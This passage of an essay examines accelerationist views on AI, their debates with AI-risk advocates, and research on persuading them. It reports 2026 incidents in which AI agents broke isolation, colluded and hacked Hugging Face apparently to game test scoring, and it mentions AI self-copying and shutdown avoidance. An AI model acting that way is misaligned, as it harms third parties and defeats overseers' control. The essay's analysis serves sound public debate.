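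Hotz also claims that the brain is close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, which would leave machines little room to be more efficient than the brain. Yudkowsky thought the brain used about a million times that minimum. Hotz estimates that a brain does 20 million billion calculations a second, and it runs on about 20 watts. If each calculation erases a single bit, the brain uses over 300,000 times the minimum. More complicated calculations would erase more bits and make that multiple smaller, but Yudkowsky's figure looks closer to the truth.

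Total computing power is also a poor guide to who would win. Hotz cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves, and said the team would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no number of people, however well practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish. He agreed that human brains still had far more computing power in total, but he thought people were bad at combining it.

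By the end, Hotz thought the central question was whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate with one another against us. He framed it as a prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray, but a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Hotz was 99% sure that complex systems in the real world couldn't escape this, but Yudkowsky thought machines clever enough to want a way out would find one.

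Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had already shown how simple programs could cooperate in the game Hotz chose. Each program reads the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate too. Hotz objected that nobody can prove such things about a huge neural network, and that a negotiator would be foolish to hand over its source code. He could have added that a program has no easy way to check that the code it has been shown is the code the other side is running. These are good objections to relying on proof, but people cooperate every day without proving anything about one another, because they expect to meet again or can enforce a contract. Hotz's game is played once and without enforcement, which makes it the hardest case for cooperation.

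Even if Hotz is right, his conclusion isn't very comforting. He imagined AIs fighting one another over resources indefinitely while people carried on with their own wars. *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, another viewer's account, allows that people might be able to play the AIs off against one another. But people could still be harmed in the fighting, even if the AIs never cooperated. Hotz said an AI would go after Jupiter before it came for him. Yudkowsky thought it would deal with humans early, because they could build a rival AI. When Patel asked what would happen after the AI had finished with the planets, Hotz said that would be a problem for future generations. So he was optimistic partly because he didn't worry much about people who would live long after him.

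Yudkowsky made some smaller concessions. He agreed that AI wouldn't improve infinitely fast, that he couldn't predict dates and that it would be difficult to kill everyone with a virus. Both men found the idea of an international authority over AI chips terrifying, but Yudkowsky still wanted one.

Neither changed Hotz's main conclusion. He wrote afterwards that an economy that doubled in size every two years "sounds awesome", and that people could handle that pace. At that rate, the economy would be about a thousand times larger after twenty years. But he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for George Hotz*) that the most obvious way for humanity to end was by amusing itself to death, and in the debate he said he worried that AI would give us everything we wanted.

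Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that debaters like these don't find one disagreement and settle it before moving on. That is a fair criticism of most of the ninety-minute debate, but Hotz and Yudkowsky came closer in the last part, when they agreed on what the question was and gave different answers.

### Verdon against Leahy

Before debating Leahy, Verdon had turned down a debate with Patel and backed out of another with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. In September 2023, he and bayeslord had argued with the entrepreneur Liron Shapira in a live audio conversation. On Doom Debates, the show he later started, Shapira says e/acc's supporters treat dangerous AI as an "illegal exception" to their rule that speeding up new technology is always the best bet. He opposes e/acc, but his description fits the debate with Leahy, which was mostly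 about whether the rule could have exceptions.

In ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), Leahy asked Verdon, the e/acc leader, whether any technology should be banned. After much hesitation, Verdon said it was possible. After they discussed leaded petrol, Leahy asked about an imaginary machine that could destroy the universe by making empty space collapse. Verdon responded by asking what would happen if there were dangerous aliens, since a civilisation that had held itself back would be unable to resist them.

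Leahy argued that growth can't be the only thing worth having, because if it were, people should accept any machine that produced more of it, however horrible the result. When Leahy said he also cared about happiness and friendship, Verdon answered that Leahy liked friendship because he had evolved to. Leahy accused him, fairly, of confusing what is with what ought to be. Verdon also admitted briefly that he valued other things in themselves besides growth and free energy. That is probably his most important concession, since it gives him a reason to reject some kinds of growth.

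Leahy also asked whether the blueprints for an F-16 fighter should be public, and then whether people should publish an AI that could design one. If the blueprints should be secret, it seems the AI should be too. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make the strongest AI available to everyone, but not for someone who only wants to share today's chatbots.

The chapter on existential risk came more than two and a half hours in and lasted nine minutes. Leahy said he didn't claim to know which technology would go wrong, or when. He argued that if people keep rolling dice and never remove the deadly faces, they will eventually roll one. Verdon didn't deny it. He agreed that people should improve institutions and make policy, but thought it was "far too early". Leahy asked him when the right time would be and how anyone would know, and Verdon said only that it wasn't now.

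Leahy shouted that Verdon had no plan, and the two moved on to rockets and Neanderthals. They missed a good chance to discuss what an AI might do that would make Verdon want rules, and what would make Leahy less afraid.

In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Verdon (Jezos) and Leahy had remarkably similar ideas of how the world works, and that Leahy noticed this too. He liked how Verdon behaved for part of the debate, when he was reasonable and asked some excellent questions. But he thought that Verdon at other times made sweeping claims and then retreated to modest ones, and that he was abusive, though only on Twitter. Both debaters said afterwards that it had been a good discussion, but Verdon then accused Leahy online of calling for violence. Leahy had been arguing that the state's monopoly on force keeps competition within limits. His example was tactless,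 but Verdon had not seemed alarmed by it at the time.

The viewer who compared AI risk with overpopulation on Mars had hoped to hear a good argument for slowing down. He came away with the same opinion about AI and less respect for Leahy, who he complained kept assuming that AI could kill everyone when that was the point under debate. The commenter who mentioned the comet watched the same three-hour debate and thought Leahy was right about everything. Two viewers are too few to show whether debates like this one persuade people, but neither is a good example of someone who was persuaded.

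### Forecasters who spent two months on the question

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They weren't accelerationists, and someone can think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely without wanting to speed up AI development.

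The two groups spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, writing and arguing, and many participants put in dozens of hours. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which left the worried group's median more than 150 times as high.

The researchers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other. They also asked what people could learn before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap, on average. Much of the disagreement was about timing. When asked about the next thousand years, the worried group gave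 a 40% chance that AI would cause something terrible, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%.

Later evidence shows that the sceptics had underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In an earlier tournament in 2022, the institute had asked how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median answer was 2.3% among superforecasters and 8.6% among AI experts and other specialists. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But when the institute checked everyone's short-term predictions that year, the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. Sceptics who badly misjudged the speed of AI progress may still have other reasons for thinking that AI won't kill us.

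Some sceptics may not know the argument as well as the institute's volunteers did. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who worried least tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so this doesn't show that learning about these ideas makes people worry.

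### People who changed their minds

Yudkowsky is the clearest example of an accelerationist who changed his mind. As a teenager in the 1990s, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and the institute he co-founded in 2000 was originally supposed to build it. He believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Over the next few years, he came to think that a machine could understand morality perfectly well without caring about it. By his own account, he changed his mind mostly by finding flaws in his own reasoning.

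The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about a different point, how soon machines might become more intelligent than people. He had thought this was thirty to fifty years away or more, but in 2023 he decided it might be much closer, and left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Hinton had never been an accelerationist, but his example shows that someone who has spent a lifetime building AI can still change his mind when the systems surprise him.

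Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett worked at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, before founding Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work. Epoch's funders included a foundation close to effective altruism. When the three announced Mechanize in April 2025, some of Epoch's admirers felt betrayed because they had thought Epoch's research was meant to help people prepare for AI, not to speed it up.

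Barnett had explained one of his reasons in an essay on LessWrong in 2023. Early writers on AI risk had stressed how hard it would be to tell a machine what people value. But GPT-4 could already make sensible judgements about ordinary moral questions, so he thought these writers should have become more optimistic. Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that they had always expected a clever AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them. Barnett's observation is fair evidence that getting an AI to understand human values is easier than many people feared, but it doesn't show whether getting it to act on them is easier too.

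The three founders gave another reason in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They argue that nobody really chooses which technologies exist, because inventors in different places often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that someone will therefore automate the economy whether or not Mechanize does. As with Sutton's forecast, an opponent could accept this and still care when it happens. The founders can also expect to make money if they succeed, but critics can't attribute their views to ignorance, because the founders knew the arguments about risk far better than most people in the industry.

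It isn't clear how much the founders of Mechanize changed their minds when they left Epoch, because they already doubted the most alarming forecasts while they worked there. Nick Bostrom is a similar case. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did more than almost any other to make people afraid of AI, and in 2026 he wrote in favour of moving quickly for the sake of people alive now. But he still thinks a catastrophe is possible, and has mostly changed what he weighs against that risk.

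### The break-ins of 2026

The viewer who kept his opinion after Verdon's debate with Leahy said what would change it. He wrote that if an AI trained to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on, "we'd probably need to slow down and figure that out".

Something similar happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly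 configured tests. The OpenAI case doesn't exactly match the Minecraft example, because OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face.

The attack seems to contradict some of the replies. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that people who predicted a catastrophe had no testable hypothesis. But one of their predictions was that an AI trained to score well would take actions its developers never intended if these raised its score. The agents did this, and they didn't need to be alive to do it. Hotz had thought that AIs would betray one another rather than work together. These agents did work together, but they came from one company and had similar aims, so they weren't in a prisoner's dilemma. His argument may still be right about rival AIs.

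The attack gives more support to Verdon's faith in many defenders. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. That is roughly what someone who distrusts central control would expect. The damage was also limited, although the next accident might be worse.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and paused much more in September after further incidents. That month Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Musk had long been both afraid of AI and determined to build it, so his support wasn't a change of mind. He had signed the letter asking for a pause in March 2023 and started his own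 AI company a few months later.

People who had argued for fewer restraints mostly kept doing so. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who wants fewer barriers for open AI models, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model voluntarily. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). David Sacks was still warning about regulatory capture in November, and the political fund that Andreessen helped finance kept campaigning for light rules until the elections.

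An accelerationist can see the pauses as good news, since the companies stopped without a law forcing them to. But in September OpenAI, whose president had helped pay for the same fund, asked for mandatory national safety rules. That was awkward for anyone who had argued that voluntary caution was enough, though people who fear regulatory capture would have predicted it.

Neither Verdon nor Andreessen appears to have commented publicly on the break-ins, so it is not known whether either has privately changed his mind. Verdon's interview with Manifold came out in the same month as the attack. In it, he said that AI should not be regulated until people understand it. By that rule, an attack that surprised the agents' own developers would be another reason to delay regulation.

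## Ways of persuading them, and how well each works

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on persuading accelerationists. Researchers have tested arguments about AI risk on the American public, and have tried to change the minds of people who believed conspiracy theories or had mistaken ideas about economics. Few of these people had much to lose by changing their minds. Accelerationists may have friends, reputations or companies that depend on their belief, so a method that works on the public will probably work less well on them.

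### Arguing about the cruxes

The most direct method is to look for a crux, a belief that would change someone's conclusion if they gave it up, and argue about that. This could persuade accelerationists who think AI will stay weak or that competition will keep it in check, because those are factual beliefs that might be wrong. It is much less likely to persuade someone who expects machines to replace us and looks forward to it.

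In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested the usual arguments about AI risk on ordinary Americans. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of a casual survey of about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or take away most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, rated it from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

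In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. If people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap this large would have appeared roughly one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, but it was among the least effective at raising their estimates.

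An early round, in which Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, went much worse. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. Accelerationists are in a similar position, since they already know the counterarguments and hear new ones from their friends.

People who know the subject well also seem harder to move. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. His host, the physicist Greg Kestin, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 members of the audience gave before and after:

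| How much they had heard of the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All of these groups started with similar estimates, so the experts could have changed theirs about as much as anyone else. But ten people is a very small sample, and only two of them changed their answers. The audience was also unusually worried to begin with, since the typical person arrived thinking catastrophe was about as likely as not. A well-read accelerationist has probably heard much the same arguments as the people in the bottom two rows, and is more hostile to them.

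It may help to choose a less exotic argument. One newcomer to effective altruism recalled dismissing the paperclip story and the idea of an overnight intelligence explosion as stupid. They changed their mind because of an argument from things they already believed: computers are fast, remember a great deal, and can out-plan people at chess. Grace and Young similarly found that the best arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. But accelerationists who have followed the debate will soon ask how a computer program could defeat humanity, and the answer usually involves some of the strange details that put newcomers off.

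The most encouraging evidence comes from research on conspiracy theories rather than AI risk. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model. Each person described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them, and the model replied to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who had been 80% sure would typically end up about 64% sure. The effect was still there two months later. It was smaller among people whose belief was important to their identity, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024).

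In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why this works by removing one ingredient at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect persisted when the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with one tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people without using facts or arguments.

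So even fairly committed people can respond to good evidence that addresses their own reasons. But conspiracy theories are mostly about past events, for which there is usually a document or witness to consult, while much of the argument about AI risk is about machines that nobody has built. The method should carry over best to checkable claims, such as the claim that big AI companies always welcome regulation, or that an AI will only do what its developers intend.

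New evidence can also let people check a forecast. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious asked conservative and liberal Americans to turn a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script about AI. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and didn't convince conservatives that AI could cause a catastrophe. The second replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a "sizable persuasive effect", and many listeners were horrified.

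Focus groups are small, and Engagious rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, so the break-in may not account for the whole effect. Most participants had also never heard of the break-in before. Accelerationists who work in AI probably heard about it the day it became public and could already explain why it didn't change their minds.

### Asking people for their view without the label

Costello and his colleagues always began by asking people what they believed and why. Asking may be even more useful with accelerationists, because you can't infer much about their beliefs from the label.

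One person who answered Grace's question about e/acc in 2026 identified as "pro-AI" rather than e/acc. They weren't sure that AI would turn out well, and thought there might be major catastrophes. They considered safety research very important and would more or less accept rules requiring certain safety practices, though they preferred insurance. But they wouldn't accept a ban, because they opposed banning technology on principle and thought it would make a sad story if humanity lost its nerve.

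Asking this person whether their principle allows any exceptions, or which safety practices they have in mind, would be more useful than arguing about the will of the universe. Telling them that AI is risky would also be pointless, since they already agree.

This method could reach people who adopted the label for fun or to be part of a group. Another of Grace's readers thought that some supporters say "accelerate at all costs" because it makes a better meme than what they really believe. In private, they can give their real opinion without disappointing anyone. With people who mean every word, the method will only show that they do. Nobody has tested whether setting the label aside makes accelerationists easier to persuade, but a researcher could easily test this by asking half of them to describe their views in their own words before hearing an argument.

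### Appealing to what accelerationists want

Someone can argue to accelerationists that caution would help them get what they already value. Psychologists call a version of this "moral reframing", which means arguing for a policy from the audience's moral principles instead of one's own. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that American conservatives became more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans.

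*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) summarises research finding that an argument can be more persuasive when it is reframed to fit the other side's values, but that people rarely do this unprompted, even when researchers offer a cash prize for being persuasive. They may not think of it, or may not know the other side well enough. AI safety advocates who talk to accelerationists about humility and precaution are probably failing to reframe in this way. They could talk instead about building things that last, or about how a reckless company can ruin an industry for everyone else.

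*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, an essay posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2025, takes this approach further than anyone else has. PauseAI is a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. The essay's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Policy decides how fast AI develops, and public opinion decides policy.
2. Visible disasters turn the public against a technology more effectively than arguments do. Nuclear power is safer than fossil fuels, but it stagnated for decades after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.
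3. If companies race ahead without safeguards, such a disaster is almost certain, and the public may then demand a slowdown that lasts for decades.
4. The worst dangers of superintelligence won't give a clear warning until it is too late. Modest safety measures might prevent the smaller disasters that would have alarmed people, while companies carry on towards the large one.

The essay concludes that each side should adopt the other's tactics. Accelerationists should accept reasonable safety measures now to avoid a long ban later. PauseAI should want companies to hurry so that something goes visibly wrong while it is still possible to recover.

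The essay was a joke, as its date suggested and the writer explained a few days later. But it made a serious argument that accelerationists would do better to accept a slowdown now in return for more powerful AI later, and at least one reader who rejected the rest of the essay agreed. Suppose, for example, that safety rules would delay AI by two years and a disaster would lead to a twenty-year ban. The rules would then bring AI sooner on average if they lowered the chance of such a ban by more than 10 percentage points.

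Many accelerationists blame regulators and activists, not accidents, for the decline of nuclear power, so they see its history as a warning against accepting a first rule on AI. They are partly right. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Countries also reacted very differently to the same accidents. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Accelerationists worried about China may add that an AI disaster might stop American companies without stopping Chinese ones. And an accelerationist with a fatal illness might prefer a gamble on getting AI soon to a better chance of getting it in ten years.

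The advice to PauseAI is much worse, because a disaster that frightened the public would probably hurt people, and nobody could control how large it was. One reader also pointed out that the comparison with nuclear power leaves out the arms race, which continued regardless of what happened at power stations.

*Explaining the Joke* makes a better objection, which is that the public's response to a disaster isn't fixed in advance, because people will fit what happens into the stories they already have. American liberals tend to see AI as hype that enriches corporations, and conservatives tend to see a race with China, so a disaster may not convince either group that AI itself is dangerous unless someone has already made that case. It compares PauseAI's work to carving out a riverbed before a flood.

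The events of 2026 support this objection. The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of visible failure the essay described, yet several weeks later most people in Engagious's focus groups hadn't heard of it, though it affected them once somebody told the story clearly. The warning to accelerationists is also weaker now, because they can reasonably reply that AI has had an alarming accident and nobody has banned it.

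### Offering d/acc as common ground

Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, a proposal to speed up defensive technologies first, lets accelerationists take AI risk seriously without joining the people they call decels. It suits accelerationists who care most about decentralisation. One of Grace's readers had met radical leftists who want AI to advance quickly so that today's powerful companies can't keep it to themselves, and another reader thought these leftists belonged with Buterin rather than with e/acc. Successionists have less reason to be interested, because d/acc is largely meant to keep humans safe and in charge.

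Nobody has measured whether d/acc changes minds. Its weakness as a means of persuasion is that an accelerationist can support air filters, better vaccines and secure software without slowing AI development at all, and then consider the matter settled. Accepting Buterin's proposals for legal liability for AI companies or an emergency pause would be the real test of whether they had been persuaded.

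Some evidence suggests that people can agree on measures without agreeing on the danger. Engagious found that people supported six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, an emergency off switch and stricter controls on chip exports. The participants weren't accelerationists, but some accelerationists might accept several of these policies for their own reasons. Someone who wants America to beat China has a reason to support export controls, and mandatory incident reporting wouldn't restrict what a company can build.

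An accelerationist who agrees to such a deal because incident reports help engineers learn may still oppose any rule that goes further, since they haven't accepted the safety advocate's reason for it.

### Messengers they trust

Safety advocates often point out how many famous researchers and executives are worried about AI, but this seems to work badly. In Grace and Young's survey, the argument from expert opinion did worse than all the others. A reader suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring, because they were described as giving extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, when the average participant had already said 24%.

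The warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei convinced many of the liberals Engagious studied but few of the conservatives. Accelerationists who fear regulatory capture have a particular reason to ignore such warnings, and a call from Altman for licences would only make them more suspicious.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) measured how much distrust of a messenger reduces persuasion. In the study, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party and saw a picture of Altman with a politician from the other side. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who had read nothing about bias and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who had read the strongest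 warning. People who had read the warning also wrote more and argued back more.

The reduction is large, but almost three-quarters of the effect remains. People can learn something from a source even when they have just heard that it is biased against them. However, the participants had only read a short message about ChatGPT minutes earlier, whereas some accelerationists have distrusted effective altruists for years and see them as personal enemies. Orthodox economists also largely agree about the misconceptions in the experiment, but there is no similar agreement about AI risk.

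Accelerationists admire people who build things, so they might listen to a founder or an engineer more than to a philosopher. Buterin is a plausible choice because he created Ethereum and shares their impatience with regulators. An investor who supported a rule that would cost him money would also be hard to accuse of backing it for profit. This is still guesswork, and when Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026, other prominent accelerationists mostly carried on as before.

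### The political right's worries about bias and power

Some accelerationists on the right fear their political opponents more than a rogue AI. Another of Grace's readers suggested that AI safety advocates could win them over by opposing AI companies that treat the right unfairly and by supporting rules against political bias in AI models.

The concern is fairly common. President Trump has issued an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, even before anyone had suggested it. Safety advocates can take the concern seriously in good faith, since people on the left have just as much reason to fear a chatbot that favours whoever controls it. They can also propose rules that are hard to abuse, such as an agency that can test for a short list of dangers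 but has no say over a model's opinions, or a law that expires unless Congress renews it.

Which danger a message describes seems to matter too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well overall but appealed especially to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

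This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. Even the lowest-ranked message could be convincing. Warnings about jobs may also be a poor choice for accelerationists, who like to point out how often such predictions have failed. A warning that terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon fits better with concerns many people on the right already have, and people can accept it without believing that a machine can have goals.

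Engagious found that conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about the risks, but preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that American rules wouldn't bind China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. This suggests that fear of China doesn't always lead people to support racing it.

None of this would persuade the roughly half of e/acc's supporters who placed themselves on the left. It might also fail with those on the right. If someone opposes safety rules only because they expect the left to write them, removing political bias from chatbots would address little of that worry.

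### Mockery and exclusion

Some effective altruists have answered accelerationists' insults with mockery of their own, saying that e/acc worships entropy. One argued that because mood and image drive the movement, critics should challenge its image. The same writer pointed out that accelerationists boast of their courage while also saying it is useless to resist the universe. This is a fairly good point, but it seems unlikely to win accelerationists over.

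Mockery probably makes its targets harder to persuade. Many engineers came to e/acc after years of hearing that their work was shameful, so another insult confirms their opinion of their critics. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, participants argued back when they believed a chatbot was against them, even though it was polite.

The effect of ridicule on onlookers is less clear. It may stop some people from adopting a label, and it may have helped make e/acc unfashionable. But hostile tactics can damage the side that uses them. A reader of *Explaining the Joke* cited experiments in which people read about protests. Average support for the movement was 3.07 when the protest was moderate, 2.60 when it was extreme and 2.62 when it was highly extreme. The essay's writer replied that people might dislike the protesters but still approve of the cause, and that approval of the cause is what matters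 in the end. The experiments are only indirect evidence about mockery, since insulting strangers online is different from blocking a road.

Exclusion keeps arguments from reaching accelerationists. The forum r/accelerate removes sceptics, so its members rarely hear an objection from someone they like, and a member who begins to have doubts may have to choose between keeping quiet and losing the group. AI safety groups that refuse to invite accelerationists also keep arguments from reaching them, and leave anyone who changes their mind with no group to join. Changing their mind would be easier if they could support a particular safety rule and still call themselves an accelerationist, and a persuader can offer them that without giving anything up.

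### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A fair test of an attempt to persuade someone is whether you would be willing to tell them what you were doing. Costello and colleagues found that their method still worked when people knew the AI meant to change their minds, presumably because the facts were just as relevant. Other methods depend more on people not noticing. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which reading a warning beforehand gave people some protection against a chatbot's attempt to change their political attitudes.

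Disputes about values need particular care, because there are fewer facts to check the persuader's claims against. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports on a small experiment in which a chatbot tried to make people's moral judgements stricter. Their average rating of how immoral certain acts were rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings in a comparison group stayed at 5.4. The chatbot could also make people more lenient. If a short chat can move people in either direction, the fact that someone changed their mind isn't evidence that their new view is right. Someone could perhaps use the same technique to persuade a successionist to value humanity, but a successionist could use it equally well to persuade other people of successionism.

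Moral reframing can be honest. A safety advocate who cares little about national pride can truthfully tell a patriot that an AI disaster would harm America. Reframing becomes dishonest if the advocate uses an argument they believe is false, or pretends to be a fellow accelerationist.

Some of the advice about public campaigns comes closer to being dishonest. Engagious planned a script that begins with harms people already worry about, uses the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophic risk, and then turns to regulation. That seems fair, because the listener hears the whole argument. Trippenbach and colleagues would rather mobilise people over jobs and children, and hope that this creates demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. Campaigners who believe in both kinds of danger can do this honestly. But if they mainly fear extinction and never mention it, they are hiding their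 reasons, and accelerationists who suspect them of a hidden agenda will be right. Such a campaign may also lead to a law that protects jobs but does nothing about extinction.

Switching sides would fail the test, because a PauseAI member who urged companies to go faster in the hope of a useful disaster could never explain the plan to the people it was supposed to persuade. *Explaining the Joke* concludes that schemes like this tend to go wrong in ways nobody foresees, and that it is better to do things that are plainly good.

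### Whether to try at all

In 2023 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum advised others to spend less time arguing with e/acc online, saying that its arguments were unusually bad and that it had little power. Much of the evidence supports this advice. At Harvard, the people who knew least about AI risk changed their views most. *Explaining the Joke*, written by someone who has handed out leaflets for PauseAI, reports that ordinary people were far easier to talk to than people who work in technology, and estimates that between a quarter and a half of them were open to the argument about extinction. In a pilot test by Wilson, 79% of people said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending an average of three minutes on material about them. Asking people to judge their own change probably exaggerates the effect, but accelerationists would be unlikely to report anything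 similar.

Arguing with e/acc can also exaggerate its importance, as Grace suspects its opponents already do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for building a broad coalition instead. It suggests that AI safety experts warned the public before building a movement that could turn people's anger into politics, and that a recent violent attack may have been a foreseeable result. Some opponents of AI celebrated the attack, while safety groups condemned it.

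However, most of the public may not need persuading about policy. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns on this issue and chose the questions, but its results fit Gallup's. But the public does not see AI as an urgent problem. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people rank it well below war, climate change and unemployment when they list important problems.

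When voters don't care much about an issue, politicians and lobbyists usually decide it. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should make voters care more. Until they do, people such as David Sacks and the donors to Leading the Future, some of whom are accelerationists, will make the decisions. They also influence the public through podcasts and political advertising. One person who replied to the 2023 advice foresaw this, pointing out that Garry Tan and the head of the software company Notion had recently adopted the label. This person thought that ignoring the movement might slow its growth but would also let accelerationists win over people who might have listened to the other side.

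The person who gave the original advice was talking only about e/acc, and thought it important to engage with other accelerationists. By 2026 those others mattered more, because e/acc had faded while people who wanted faster AI for more ordinary reasons had reached the White House. A long argument with an anonymous account on X achieves little unless other people are reading it. An official who can block a bill is worth a great deal of patience, even if the chance of success is small. It would be enough for the official to accept that a particular test or reporting rule was worth having, even without becoming afraid of AI. Concern about China or biological weapons might be reason enough, or the fear that an accident would turn voters against the whole industry.
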